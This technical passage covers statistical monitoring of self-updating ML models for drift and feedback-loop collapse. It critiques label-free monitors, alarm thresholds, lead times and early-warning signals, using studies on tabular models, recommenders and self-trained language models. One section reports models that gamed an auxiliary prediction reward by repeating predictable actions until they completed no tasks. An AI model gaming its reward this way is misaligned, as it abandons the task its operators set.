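Some averaging is unavoidable. Fang (2026), in *Anytime Valid Conformal Prediction on Streaming Time Series*, studies prediction intervals, which are meant to contain the true value with a set frequency. Fang proves that no method can guarantee the reliability of every interval if the data may change in any way, because they can change just after the model issues the interval. The length of the averaging period matters because, as Fang notes, one failure barely moves an average over several months but dominates an average over a week.

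### Sliding windows and restarts

In the example, the average over a window of the latest 100 batches crosses the limit after 11 bad batches, however many good ones came before. With a window of 1,000, it takes 101 bad batches. Shin and colleagues point out that the best window length depends on the size of the change, which nobody knows in advance.

Using a window weakens the guarantee. An ordinary interval for each window has the same fault as the daily 5% test. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) discarded results from an earlier version for this reason.

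The operator can restore the guarantee by giving each new window a smaller share of the error probability, as *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) does with the 6/(π²t²) rule. The margin then keeps growing. With 200 random labels in each window, a total error probability of 5% and Hoeffding's formula for the margin, it grows from 9 percentage points in the first window to 21 in the thousandth. Fang's method for recent averages has a related drawback, which disappears over time only if the windows keep getting longer.

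Another option is to set the threshold by trial. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation* ran its detector on 50 healthy streams, recorded the highest reading in each and set the threshold at the 97th percentile of those readings. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) applied CUSUM and four other detectors to averages over the last 20 turns of a conversation. It chose the most sensitive threshold that gave an alarm in at most 5% of streams without a change. Trials were necessary because successive averages share 19 of their 20 values, so the usual CUSUM formula does not apply.

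Thresholds set this way are reliable only for streams of similar length and kind. The 97th percentile of 50 readings also depends almost entirely on the two highest. In a self-updating system, only streams from before the first update are certain to be free of drift, and they don't show how much harmless updates move the signal.

Restarting the test at fixed times also limits how much healthy history can dilute a failure. But an operator who restarts a 5% test every month could have up to a 46% chance of a false alarm over a year if the months are independent. Each restart also discards the evidence of any harm that began shortly before it. Restarting with every model update would be worse. A product that releases a version every five hours and gets 20 labels a day collects about four labels per version, so the cumulative sum could never reach 10. The operator should carry the sum across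 updates, unlike an average that describes a single version.

### Combining several signals

An operator with several signals can raise an alarm when any one of them fires or only when all of them do. If any one is enough, the false alarms add up. With five cumulative sums, each with an average run length of 1,024 days, the combined average run length could be as low as about 205 days. Multiplying the threshold for M by the number of signals restores the original guarantee. With five signals, this adds 2.3 to the threshold for S and about 1.1 days to the delay in the audit example.

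Dandapanthula and Ramdas prove that this correction works even if the signals are related, provided each remains valid given everything the operator has seen in the others. In their simulation of 100 healthy signals over 400 steps, uncorrected thresholds gave at least one false alarm in 97% of runs. Thresholds 100 times as high reduced this to 3%.

The operator can also average the M values of all the signals and compare the average with the original threshold. This rule raises an alarm at least as early as the corrected any-one rule, and it can fire when several signals show moderate evidence but none is conclusive. It does not identify which signal changed.

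Pooling helps most when many signals change together. Another of Dandapanthula and Ramdas's simulations used 50 independent signals and average run lengths of about 1,000 steps. When half the signals changed, adding up the individual cumulative sums detected the change in 8 steps, while waiting for any single sum to cross its threshold took 27. When only five changed, the delays were 37 and 44 steps. Signals from one model are rarely independent, so a threshold for the total has to come from that system's own healthy data.

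An operator who tracks 100 categories separately may want to know which ones have changed. To identify them, Dandapanthula and Ramdas lower the threshold as more categories show strong evidence. When half of 100 signals changed, this rule identified about 40% of the changed signals within 50 steps, compared with 13% for the fixed corrected threshold. The rule guarantees a limit on the expected proportion of reported signals that are false, but that limit rises the longer monitoring continues.

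Requiring all signals to fire before raising an alarm reduces false alarms, but the size of the reduction depends on how the signals are related. Two independent signals that each fire wrongly 5% of the time will both do so 0.25% of the time. If they always fire together, the false alarm rate stays at 5% because the second signal adds no information.

A fair comparison gives both rules the same total false-alarm rate. Suppose each of two independent signals detects a certain harm 80% of the time when its false-alarm rate is 5%. The table shows what happens when the operator adjusts the signals' thresholds so that the total false-alarm rate under each rule is 5%.

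| Rule | False-alarm rate of each signal | Detection if the harm moves both signals | Detection if it moves only one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either signal | 2.5% | 91% | 71% |
| Both signals | 22% | 92% | 21% |

The rules work equally well when the harm moves both signals, but requiring both to move works much worse when one does not react. This can happen in self-reinforcing drift. In the collapse that Shafayat and colleagues observed, per-token entropy rose while the final answers became nearly identical, so a rule that required both per-token entropy and marginal entropy to fall would have missed it.

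Requiring both signals makes more sense when harmless events can set off either one but rarely set off both. For example, a seasonal rise in fraud changes the output shares but doesn't necessarily increase the live model's disagreement with its frozen copy. The operator also has to allow some time between the two alarms, because one signal may react weeks before the other. Each signal still needs its own alarm for failures that only it can detect, perhaps with a higher threshold.

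## False alarms when the world changes harmlessly

An alarm that uses no labels can fire in only 5% of ordinary weeks and still fire almost every time customers, seasons or products change harmlessly. The 5% is the rate of chance alarms while nothing changes, and few deployed systems stay unchanged for long.

### What unlabelled data cannot settle

A statistic computed without labels depends only on inputs and outputs. Suppose a filter marks 80 of 1,000 messages as advertising. The filter is working if those 80 are advertising and failing badly if they are invoices, but the records look the same in both cases, so any alarm computed from them reacts the same way. The alarm can detect that the data or the outputs have changed, but concluding that the answers are wrong requires a further assumption. The monitor for adapting classifiers, which raised no alarm on two harmless streams, relies on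 such an assumption about the model's uncertainty.

Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, work out which changes in the data matter. For a model that stays the same, the loss of accuracy is the average over the original data of

(r − 1) × ℓ,

where r is how many times as common a case has become, and ℓ is 1 if the model gets that case wrong and 0 if it gets it right. Cases the model gets right contribute nothing, however much their shares change. Harm depends entirely on how much of the data moves onto the model's mistakes.

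The table applies this to a filter that is good at everything except foreign-language messages.

| | Error rate | Original mix | More newsletters | More foreign-language | No foreign-language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal messages | 2% | 60% | 30% | 50% | 70% |
| Newsletters | 2% | 30% | 60% | 30% | 30% |
| Foreign-language messages | 40% | 10% | 10% | 20% | 0% |
| Total variation from original (points) | | | 30 | 10 | 10 |
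| Overall error | | 5.8% | 5.8% | 9.6% | 2.0% |

The flood of newsletters causes no harm, although it changes the mix three times as much as the extra foreign-language messages, which do. The last two columns have the same total variation, but the error rises in one and falls in the other. If the correct answer to each input stays the same, the error can't rise by more points than the total variation. Total variation therefore puts an upper limit on the damage, but a high value doesn't show that any occurred.

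When a system updates itself, its set of mistakes also changes. That set can grow while the inputs stay the same, and a monitor that tracks only inputs would miss the harm.

### Seven harmless changes in tabular data

The same paper tests a monitor called CALD on tabular foundation models, which learn from millions of artificial tables. Given some labelled rows of a new table, these models can predict the labels of its other rows without further training.

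CALD takes 128 labelled rows from the original data and 128 new rows without labels. It briefly trains the model's final layers to answer the labelled rows correctly while contradicting the model's earlier predictions on the new rows. If the new rows resemble the old ones, these aims conflict, and the loss (the training penalty for poor predictions) on the labelled rows stays high. If the new rows are very different, the model can do both. CALD raises an alarm when the loss falls below the lowest 5% of values from 50 trial runs on original data.

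Nguyen and colleagues ran CALD and 15 simpler methods on 14 changes in data. They counted a change as harmless if accuracy fell by no more than 4.8 points, a margin based on how much accuracy could vary by chance in their samples. The table shows how often three alarms fired on the seven harmless changes. TabPFN and TabICL are tabular models, and the last column shows results for an alarm that fires when the model's average confidence drops.

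| Data | What changed | Accuracy (points) | CALD, TabPFN | CALD, TabICL | Confidence alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | Men to women | +9.4 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Diabetes Readmission | Emergency to planned admissions | +2.3 | 92% | 100% | 36% |
| Amazon Reviews | Different reviewers | −1.5 | 8% | 13% | 22% |
| Credit Default | University to graduate-school education | −2.8 | 100% | 24% | 45% |
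| Folktables | Different US states | −3.1 | 2% | 58% | 47% |
| Bank Marketing | Before and after the 2008 crash | −4.4 | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| CelebA | Reversed link between hair colour and sex | −4.5 | 73% | 3% | 37% |
| Average | | | 53% | 43% | 55% |

All three alarms had a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%. On the seven harmful changes, they fired in 77%, 95% and 95% of trials on average. The paper concludes that CALD offers the best balance of the methods it compared, but these averages only weakly support that conclusion. The confidence alarm detected harmful changes as often as the better version of CALD, with 12 percentage points more false alarms. An alarm on rising prediction entropy detected 96% of the harmful cases and fired on 58% of the harmless ones. CALD's figures may also slightly overstate its performance, because the researchers chose its learning rate for each dataset using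 data they knew had changed. They report that a fixed rate gave similar detection on average.

CALD raised no alarm on Adult Income, but this is weaker evidence than it seems that CALD avoids false alarms. It reacts only when the loss on the labelled rows falls, and here the loss clearly rose. An alarm for changes in either direction would probably have fired.

Some of the false alarms are also debatable. TabPFN's error rose from 9.8% to 14.1% on Bank Marketing and from 4.8% to 9.2% on CelebA. An operator who tolerates a rise of at most 3 percentage points would want both alarms. A false-alarm rate on changing data therefore means little unless it is reported with the rise in error that counts as harmful.

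### Adding a second signal

To remove false alarms, Nguyen and colleagues propose combining CALD with the drop in confidence, which is the average probability the model gives to the correct labels of the original rows minus its average confidence in its answers to the new rows. The combined alarm fires only when both signals cross their thresholds, so adding the second signal can only remove alarms.

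The table above gives an upper limit on the remaining alarms, assuming that the confidence results come from TabPFN and that the second signal keeps its 5% threshold. On Diabetes Readmission, the combination could fire in at most 36% of trials instead of 92%. The limit is 45% instead of 100% on Credit Default, and 37% instead of 73% on CelebA. The average over the seven datasets would drop from 53% to at most 32%.

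On Bank Marketing, the combination would still fire in 98% of trials. The original data came from a Portuguese bank's sales calls in May to August 2008, and the new data came from October and November. In between, the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, and the interest rates and consumer-confidence figures in the data changed abruptly. The model became less confident in every trial, and its accuracy fell, but not by enough to count as harmful. A stricter confidence threshold could prevent this alarm but might also prevent alarms about changes that were only slightly worse.

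The combination also loses some correct alarms. On heart-disease data from a different hospital, CALD with TabPFN detected the harmful change in 71% of trials, and confidence alone detected it in 74%. Requiring both to raise an alarm would detect it in between 45% and 71% of trials.

Using confidence as the second signal has a more serious weakness when drift is self-reinforcing, because it works only if confidence falls when accuracy does. In majority-vote training, a model's confidence can rise while its accuracy collapses. The confidence check would then suppress an alarm that the operator needed.

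### D3M and plausible alternative models

An earlier paper with the same lead author, *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025), describes a monitor called D3M that is designed to ignore harmless change. D3M trains a classifier whose last layer gives a range of plausible scores for each label instead of a single score, then draws repeatedly from these ranges to produce many alternative sets of answers. For each batch of inputs, it measures how often each alternative set differs from the classifier's usual answers and records the highest rate of disagreement.

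Suppose the alternative model that disagrees most with the deployed model does so on 9 of 50 new inputs, or 18%. Before release, the operator calculated this maximum disagreement rate for many batches of the original data. If the rate was below 16% in nine out of ten batches, the new batch triggers an alarm at a 10% false-alarm setting. In use, the monitor needs only the model and the stored rates, not labels or training data.

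The method works if the training data determine the answers to familiar inputs, in whatever proportions those inputs appear, but not the answers to unfamiliar ones. Its guarantees depend on assumptions about how the data change and how the correct answers relate to the inputs. The alternatives will keep agreeing with one another if the correct answers to familiar inputs change, and they can also all make the same mistake.

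Drawing from the last layer alone produces alternative models that mostly agree, so D3M also picks each label at random according to its probability. With unadjusted probabilities, if a model gives one label 90% and another 10%, the randomly picked label contradicts the model's prediction 10% of the time, even if all the alternatives are identical. D3M therefore partly measures average uncertainty. If updates had made a model overconfident, the disagreement D3M measures could fall as the model's errors grew.

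The table shows how often D3M detected three harmful changes at the 10% setting. Detectron, an older method, needs the training data and further training while the model is in use.

| Data | D3M, 10 inputs | D3M, 20 inputs | D3M, 50 inputs | Detectron, 50 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease, different hospitals | 38% | 25% | 69% | 82% |
| Everyday photographs, newly collected | 40% | 45% | 74% | 83% |
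| Tissue images, different hospitals | 89% | 93% | 99% | 96% |

D3M's results on heart disease varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 19 to 33 points, so the dip at 20 inputs is probably noise.

To test D3M on harmless change, the researchers trained a model on hospital records from before 2018 to predict death within 14 days. The model lost little or no performance in the following years, and D3M kept false alarms low at a 5% setting. When they trained on patients aged 18 to 52 and added growing numbers from other age groups, performance clearly fell and D3M detected the change. These results are encouraging, but one gradual change in one hospital dataset is a much narrower test than CALD's seven harmless changes.

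### WATCH and the errors to expect

The monitor in *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) requires the correct answer to each new case, but it adjusts its baseline to the current mix of inputs.

Suppose a model's reference set contains 20 young patients and 80 older ones. The model made large errors on 2 of the young patients and 32 of the older ones, or 34% overall. If 80% of new patients are young, the rate of large errors should fall to 16%. A test that compared new errors directly with the reference set would detect the difference and could raise an alarm even though the model was making fewer large errors. WATCH instead gives each young reference patient a weight of 4 and each older one a weight of 0.25, which brings the expected rate to 16%. If a new infection then raises the rate of large errors among young patients to 40%, the overall rate will be higher than the change in patient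 mix can explain.

WATCH runs two monitors. One tracks only the inputs and starts the weighting of reference errors when the inputs change. The weights come from a classifier that learns to distinguish new inputs from old ones. The main monitor ranks each new error among the weighted reference errors and bets on the ranks, as the earlier entropy test does. If the main monitor's assumptions hold, its chance of ever raising a false alarm is also at most 1%.

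The proof requires accurate weights and an unchanged relationship between inputs and correct answers. If a clinic starts treating patients older than any in the reference set, no weighting can represent them, and WATCH should raise an alarm. The proof also requires that new cases do not depend on the order of earlier ones once the overall collection is known. The researchers added this condition after finding a counterexample to their original theorem. A self-updating system could violate the condition, because the order in which a model learns from cases can affect which cases come next.

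In the main experiment with a harmless change, the inputs to a model of medical spending changed after 500 of 3,000 cases, but the model's prediction intervals still contained the true value at least 90% of the time. Averaged over 200 runs, the test statistic passed the alarm threshold for the unweighted test but not for WATCH. Individual runs can differ from the average, so this does not give a false-alarm rate. In an experiment that changed the brightness of some images, WATCH raised no alarm for mild and moderate changes but did for the most severe.

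On three datasets where the relationship between inputs and answers changed, WATCH took an average of 116, 190 and 173 cases to raise an alarm. The method of Podkopaev and Ramdas, with the same 1% limit on false alarms, took 537, 603 and 803. WATCH is probably faster partly because it reacts to any change in the errors that the weights can't explain, including a fall, whereas the other method tests for a rise in the share of intervals that miss the true value.

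D3M suits systems whose labels arrive late or never, while WATCH can detect changes only as quickly as its labels arrive. Comparing WATCH's two monitors also gives an initial diagnosis. If only the input monitor reacts, the change is probably harmless. If both react, the inputs have changed too much for the weighting to handle. If only the main monitor reacts, the method's interpretation is that the correct answers have changed. In a self-updating system, the model might have changed instead, and WATCH alone cannot distinguish between these two causes.

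### A benchmark that no warning method passed

Mullett (2026), in *Benchmarking Recursive-Collapse Warning Claims Under Matched False-Positive Control*, compares warning methods for systems whose outputs are fed back into them. To qualify, a method had to raise false alarms on between 3% and 7% of the control cases, in which no collapse followed. This rule prevents a method from looking sensitive merely because it raises alarms often.

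One test replayed film ratings from the MovieLens dataset and updated a recommender 50 times in succession for each user. Mullett counted a collapse if the recommender failed to recover held-back films that the user had liked. The recommender collapsed for 35,584 users, and 4,755 others served as controls. None of the 105 settings of standard methods qualified. The closest raised an alarm for 1.4% of the controls and 11% of the users with a collapse.

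The other test used trading data from around the volatility crash of February 2018 and the market-wide trading halts of March 2020, split into two-hour segments. The closest setting that raised any alarms fired on 5 of 38 controls and 1 of 16 crisis segments. Mullett's own detector, which required three signals to be extreme at once, never fired in either test at its planned setting.

In the film replay, as expected, small disturbances grew more, past behaviour persisted more and diversity was lower on average before a collapse. But the differences in these three signals were only 0.10, 0.08 and 0.17 standard deviations. If diversity followed a bell curve in both groups, a threshold with a 5% false-alarm rate would detect only about 7% of collapses. The results also depended on the number of updates. With 40 instead of 50, the difference in growth reversed, and with 60 the other two signals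 showed no clear difference. In the market data, the same pattern appeared in averages over the last 30 minutes of each segment, but the minute-by-minute differences were indistinguishable from zero.

The failure to qualify is weaker evidence than it sounds because, with 38 market controls, a setting had to give exactly two false alarms to fall inside the band. One false alarm gives a rate of 2.6%, and three give 7.9%. With the band widened to 2–8%, one setting qualified when Mullett divided the market data into one-hour segments.

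The film replay has enough controls that an operator with a finely adjustable threshold could usually set it to fire on about 5% of them. The benchmark's settings were much coarser. In the version with 40 updates, two neighbouring settings of one method differed by more than 3,500 false alarms. The result therefore rules out only the tested settings, and other thresholds for the same signals remain untested. The setting that came closest fired too rarely to fall within the band, but it fired eight times as often on collapsed users as on controls. This is partly because it monitored runs of failed recommendations, which are close to the definition of collapse.

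No real user reacted to the recommendations in the replay. Mullett had also not yet run comparison recommenders, such as one that picks films at random, so nobody knows whether the small average differences come from feedback.

### How many alarms are real

Even a fairly accurate alarm is usually wrong when collapse is rare. Suppose a weekly alarm has a 5% false-alarm rate and a 90% chance of detecting a collapse, and one true collapse occurs in 200 weeks. The 199 healthy weeks produce about 10 false alarms, and the collapse produces 0.9 real ones on average. The share of alarms that are real is

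0.9 / (0.9 + 9.95) = 8%.

Harmless changes lower this share further. The last column of the table assumes that ten of the healthy weeks include a harmless change and that the alarm fires in half of them, which is close to CALD's average. The table assumes 90% detection throughout, although in practice a stricter threshold would lower it.

| False-alarm rate in unchanged weeks | Real share, no harmless changes | Real share, ten harmless changes |
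|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8% | 6% |
| 1% | 31% | 12% |
| 0.1% | 82% | 15% |

A stricter threshold removes most false alarms caused by chance, but it may do little about those caused by harmless changes. An operator can estimate how often harmless changes trigger the alarm by running it on a model that never updates, using a year or more of stored inputs from periods when audits found no harm. Every alarm in that trial is false, and many will coincide with known events such as holidays or product launches.

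The alarm in the example fires about once every 18 weeks, so an 8% share can still be acceptable if each alarm prompts only an hour of checks.

### What to check after an alarm

The operator should first run the frozen copy on the fixed probe set. If its answers differ from the recorded ones by more than normal sampling variation, something in the software or settings has changed, and further comparisons will be misleading until someone fixes it.

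The next step is to run the frozen copy on the live inputs from both the reference period and the alarm period and calculate the signal that raised the alarm.

| Live model's signal | Frozen copy's signal | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Moved | Moved by a similar amount | The world changed |
| Moved | Did not move | The updates changed the model, possibly through the loop |
| Moved | Moved, but much less | Both |
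| Did not move | Moved | The updates offset a change in the data, either by adapting well or by hiding it |

Suppose an assistant normally responds to 20% of requests with a clarifying question, and this rises to 30%. If the frozen copy responds to 29% of the same new requests with a clarifying question, people are probably making vaguer requests. If the frozen copy's rate is still 20%, the updates caused the rise. If its rate is 24%, about 4 points of the rise come from the requests and 6 from the updates.

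This comparison can make a rare event much easier to find. If it eliminates 90% of the false alarms in the earlier example and mistakenly eliminates 10% of the real ones, the share of alarms that are real rises from 8% to 45%.

The comparison suggests why the outputs changed but does not establish whether the change is harmful, so the last step is a small labelled audit. If only the live model's outputs shifted, labelling a few dozen cases where it disagrees with the frozen copy may be enough. If both models' outputs shifted, as they do in the earlier screening example when the disease becomes more common, the audit needs a random sample of live outputs.

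### When the frozen copy misleads

Comparing the live model with a frozen copy gives the wrong diagnosis when the live model has changed the people who use it. Suppose a recommender shows more and more horror films, and its users come to prefer them. The frozen copy receives the same viewing histories, full of horror, and recommends horror as well. Because both models' recommendations have shifted, the comparison suggests that the change came from the outside world, although the feedback loop caused it.

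To tell whether the live model or an outside trend is causing a rise in horror viewing, the operator needs some users whom the live model has not influenced. A frozen copy of the model could make recommendations to a small random group from the start. If horror viewing rises only among the other users, the live model is the likely cause. If it rises equally in both groups, an outside trend is more likely. The comparison is less reliable if users in different groups influence one another, and it measures only the effect of the model's updates, because the frozen copy influences its own users too.

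A similar problem can arise within a single conversation, because an assistant's later inputs include its own earlier replies. A frozen copy that reads the whole conversation may therefore imitate the live model's new habits. Comparing the models only on opening messages avoids this, although previous conversations may have influenced those messages too.

The frozen copy also becomes outdated. After a year of new products and slang, it may answer many ordinary requests poorly, while the live model has correctly learned what they mean. The two will then differ even if the loop is doing no harm. The operator can add a newer frozen copy, but should keep the original, because the newer one may already contain some of the drift.

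## How much warning the signals give

An operator who knows that an alarm is real still needs time to act on it. The lead time depends as much on the definition of failure as on the signal, so the same alarm can come three rounds early under one definition and give no advance warning under another.

### Entropy and the five story models

Zhang (2026), in *Silent Collapse*, measured lead time in language models that trained on their own text. A small model first trained on TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories. Later generations trained on real stories mixed with text from earlier generations, which made up 25% of the data in generation 1, 50% in generation 2, 75% in generation 3 and 100% from generation 4 onwards. After each generation, Zhang measured the model's prediction entropy on the same 2,000 prompts.

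The alarm fired when entropy fell below half its starting value. A run failed when perplexity on real stories rose above five times its lowest level so far and never came back down. Over five runs with different random seeds, the median alarm came in generation 4 and the median failure in generation 6, with a median lead time of two generations.

These results call for caution. When entropy alone was ambiguous, Zhang used whichever signal came first, entropy or a slowdown in how much the model's internal representations changed between generations. Zhang also reports that the alarm preceded failure in all five runs, but the paper's quartiles contradict this. The lower and upper quartiles are generations 4 and 6 for the alarms, and both are generation 6 for the failures. With five runs, at least one alarm must have come in the same generation as that run's failure or later.

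The median alarm also came in the first generation trained on no real stories, so anyone who knew the schedule could have given the same warning without measuring anything.

Zhang then used entropy to control training, cutting the synthetic share as entropy fell. None of the five controlled runs collapsed, and their final perplexity averaged 11.9. But perplexity was lower, at 10.9, with a constant synthetic share of 27%, which Zhang chose afterwards to match the average of the controlled runs. It was 11.6 when Zhang made the same adjustments in random order. The models benefited from less synthetic text, but using entropy to time the cuts made little difference.

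### What waiting costs

To test whether acting early makes recovery easier, Zhang took four checkpoints from one run and trained each on synthetic text with a little real text added. The table shows the perplexity each reached (lower is better).

| Recovery starts from | 0.5% real text, 400 steps | 2% real text, 800 steps | 10% real text, 1,600 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation 2 | 64 | 51 | 41 |
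| Generation 4 | 57 | 45 | 37 |
| Generation 6 | 92 | 54 | 38 |
| Generation 8 | 124 | 61 | 39 |

Starting the intervention at generation 4 (the median alarm) instead of generation 6 (the median failure) made a large difference when the intervention used the least real text, but almost none when it used 80 times as much. Two generations of warning therefore help most when an operator has little real data in reserve.

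Zhang concludes that recovery becomes harder before the failure is visible. The table doesn't clearly support this, because recovery from generation 4 went better than from generation 2 at every level of effort. Recovery first became harder at generation 6, and all the figures come from a single run.

### The same rules applied to GPT-2

Zhang repeated the experiment with GPT-2, a larger language model, and Wikipedia text. One run omitted the entropy control, and another always included 10% real text. The paper reports the figures for every generation, so readers can test the alarm against other definitions of failure.

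| Generation | Entropy, no control | Perplexity, no control | Entropy, 10% real text | Perplexity, 10% real text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.48 | 30.9 | 3.48 | 30.9 |
| 1 | 3.07 | 25.7 | 2.15 | 27.8 |
| 2 | 2.64 | 23.0 | 1.69 | 32.9 |
| 3 | 2.12 | 25.2 | 1.71 | 34.0 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 50.1 | 1.79 | 33.8 |
| 5 | 1.05 | 74.7 | 1.79 | 33.6 |
| 6 | 0.94 | 102.5 | 1.87 | 33.3 |
| 7 | 0.87 | 130.0 | 1.98 | 31.9 |
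| 10 | 0.78 | 208.0 | 2.21 | 29.7 |

In the uncontrolled run, entropy falls below 1.74, half its starting value, at generation 4. Perplexity is already 50.1 by then, more than twice its low of 23.0. Under Zhang's rule, the run fails only at generation 7, when perplexity exceeds 115, five times its low. That gives three generations of warning, but few operators would wait for a fivefold rise before calling a model broken. If failure means that perplexity has doubled, the lead time is zero.

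The run with 10% real text also crosses the line, at generations 2 and 3, but it never collapses. Its perplexity peaks at 34.0 and then falls to 29.7, slightly better than at the start. By Zhang's definition of failure, this is a false alarm, and it comes two generations earlier than the correct alarm in the other run.

Zhang defines the hidden phase of collapse as a period when entropy is below half its starting value while perplexity is still close to its starting value. In the GPT-2 experiment, only the run that stayed healthy fits this definition. In the collapsing run, perplexity was already 62% above its starting value when entropy fell below half of its own.

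Changing the alarm threshold does not solve the problem. An alarm at 75% of the starting entropy would fire at generation 3 in the collapsing run, one generation before perplexity doubled. But it would also fire at generation 4 in a third GPT-2 run, which used Zhang's entropy control, while that run's perplexity was still improving. An alarm at 40% would fire only in the collapsing run, but not until generation 4, when perplexity doubled. Only someone who had already seen all three runs would know to choose 40%.

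### A rule fixed before the test

Wang (2026) tested the alarm in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* more fairly, by fixing the rule in advance and including healthy runs. Wang trained language models on household tasks in a text-based simulation, with a small extra reward for predicting what they would observe next. The models learned to repeat actions with predictable results, and by the end they predicted perfectly but completed no tasks.

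Wang's alarm fires once entropy has declined, prediction accuracy has reached 95%, and attempts at a task have reached 95% of the maximum length. Wang set these thresholds on four collapsed runs and then applied them once to 14 other runs. Three of the 14 collapsed, and the alarm fired 73, 53 and 13 steps before the collapses, in runs of about 150 steps.

The alarm also fired in one of the 11 runs that did not collapse. That run later scored slightly below the baseline, so the alarm may have been partly right. With only 11 runs, the actual false-alarm rate could be from below 1% to about 41%.

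Entropy alone would have been a worse signal, because it fell to 0.04 in one healthy run just before the success rate rose from 28% to 59%. But when Wang trained a larger model in a different way, two of three runs collapsed without the attempts growing longer, so the rule could not have detected those collapses.

The lead time here also depends on what counts as failure. Wang counts from the alarm to the first evaluation with a success rate of 6.5% or less from which the model never recovers. In one run, that evaluation came at step 130, and the first with no successes came at step 135. Wang puts the lead at 15 to 30 steps when it is measured to the start of the decline in performance.

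An early alarm matters in this system because nothing Wang tried after a collapse reversed it. In one attempt, 70 steps after the success rate first hit zero, Wang removed the reward scaling that had caused the collapse, but the model solved nothing over the next 50 steps. Withdrawing the prediction reward during the early period of improvement prevented collapse.

In some runs, the warning signal does not visibly change before performance drops. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) follows a model that started reinforcement learning after too much fine-tuning on examples. Between steps 50 and 200, the share of problems it solved at least once in ten attempts fell from 53% to 18%, and the model's entropy fell by 62%.

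### Critical slowing down

All these alarms react to a decline that has already begun. Ecologists have looked for an earlier sign that a lake or a fish population is becoming easier to tip into a different state, while its average state still looks normal. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* (Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes, 2026) reviews the leading candidate, critical slowing down. Near many tipping points, the forces that return a system to its usual state weaken, so it takes longer to recover from small disturbances.

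Suppose a system retains a share a of any deviation from one step to the next, while new random disturbances keep arriving. The correlation between successive values is then a, and the variance is proportional to

1 / (1 − a²).

If a rises from 0.5 to 0.9, a disturbance takes 6.6 steps to halve instead of 1, and the variance grows fourfold. Researchers therefore look for rising variance and rising autocorrelation, meaning that each value resembles the previous one more closely.

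These signs can miss a sudden shift or give a false alarm. Boettiger, Ross and Hastings (2013), in *Early warning signals*, conclude that some sudden shifts occur without slowing down, and that a system can slow down without shifting suddenly. *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning* gives examples of missed shifts in ecological models. Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, identify classes of systems that always show the warning signs despite having no tipping point.

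Studying only systems that collapsed makes the signals look more reliable than they are. In *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, Boettiger and Hastings (2012) simulated populations in a constant environment, and 266 of them died out by chance. Just before these extinctions, variance and autocorrelation tended to rise more than in the simulated populations as a whole. A population that happens to drift towards extinction passes through a series of unusually low values, which produces the same pattern as slowing down. The same bias can affect rules of thumb from machine learning. Verma's figure of 30 to 100 steps, for example, describes failed runs and doesn't measure how many successful runs show the same signals.

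The signals have mostly performed poorly on data from real ecosystems. *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data* (O'Brien, Deb and colleagues, 2023) tested many indicators on plankton records from nine lakes and found that most did no better than chance. One machine-learning method recognised 92% of the approaching transitions in monthly data, but correctly identified only 20% of the records without one. When the researchers scaled its training data differently, it recognised only 12% of the transitions but correctly identified 77% of the records without one.

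*Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues, 2026) separates three questions that are easy to confuse: whether the system slows down before it collapses, whether anyone can detect the slowing in the available data, and whether the slowing distinguishes systems that will collapse from those that won't.

In mathematical models of honeybee colonies, the answer to the first question was yes. The second was harder, because the signals became statistically significant only after about 1,600 days of simulated records, and a single year of data was not enough no matter how often the researchers sampled it.

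For the third question, they used temperature records from ten real hives, five of which collapsed after a mite infestation. They calculated how often each signal ranked a collapsing hive above a surviving one. Guessing would get this right 50% of the time. Variance scored 32% with daily averages and 53% with readings every 20 minutes, and autocorrelation scored 48% and 38%. A fall in average temperature did best, at 57% and 66%, but ten hives are too few for firm conclusions.

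A more sensitive threshold gives earlier warning but more false alarms. In *Including trait-based early warning signals helps predict population collapse*, a threshold of one standard deviation gave warnings up to 16 days ahead, but more than half of its signals were false positives. At two standard deviations, the false-positive rate was about 10%, and the method detected up to 65% of the collapses.

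Among the detectors that raised any alarms in Mullett's market test, a detector of rising autocorrelation came closest to qualifying, but it raised them more often in calm periods than in crises.

### Does entropy collapse come without warning?

Truong and Truong argue that slowing down cannot help with self-training systems, because their entropy collapses in a sudden jump that gives no advance warning. In their model, a system has N possible outputs. Each round raises every output's probability p to the power α, rescales the results and mixes in a share β of outside data spread evenly over all outputs:

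new p = (1 − β) × p^α / Σ p^α + β/N.

An α above 1 sharpens the distribution, as in the toy loop, where α was 2. The outputs stay evenly spread as long as α is below a threshold of 1/(1 − β). With 50 outputs and β = 0.003, the threshold is 1.003, and the entropy at which the system settles drops from 3.91 to 1.18 nats when α passes it. Truong and Truong conclude that recovery time and variance remain finite right up to the threshold.

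The drop follows from their equations, but the conclusion about warning does not. Their own stability analysis shows that each round multiplies a small deviation from the even spread by

(1 − β)α.

This factor approaches 1 as the system nears the threshold, so recovery takes longer. The table gives the number of rounds a small disturbance takes to shrink or grow by a factor of 2.7, which is the usual measure of recovery time. It also gives the sampling temperature that corresponds to each α.

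| α | Temperature | Factor per round | Effect on a small disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1.11 | 0.897 | Shrinks in 9 rounds |
| 0.99 | 1.01 | 0.987 | Shrinks in 77 rounds |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.997 | Shrinks in 333 rounds |
| 1.01 | 0.99 | 1.007 | Grows in 144 rounds |
| 1.10 | 0.91 | 1.097 | Grows in 11 rounds |
| 1.43 | 0.70 | 1.424 | Grows in 3 rounds |

The model recovers more slowly before it collapses. Between α = 0.9 and α = 1.0, recovery time grows 36-fold, and the variance grows about 33-fold if the random disturbances stay the same size.

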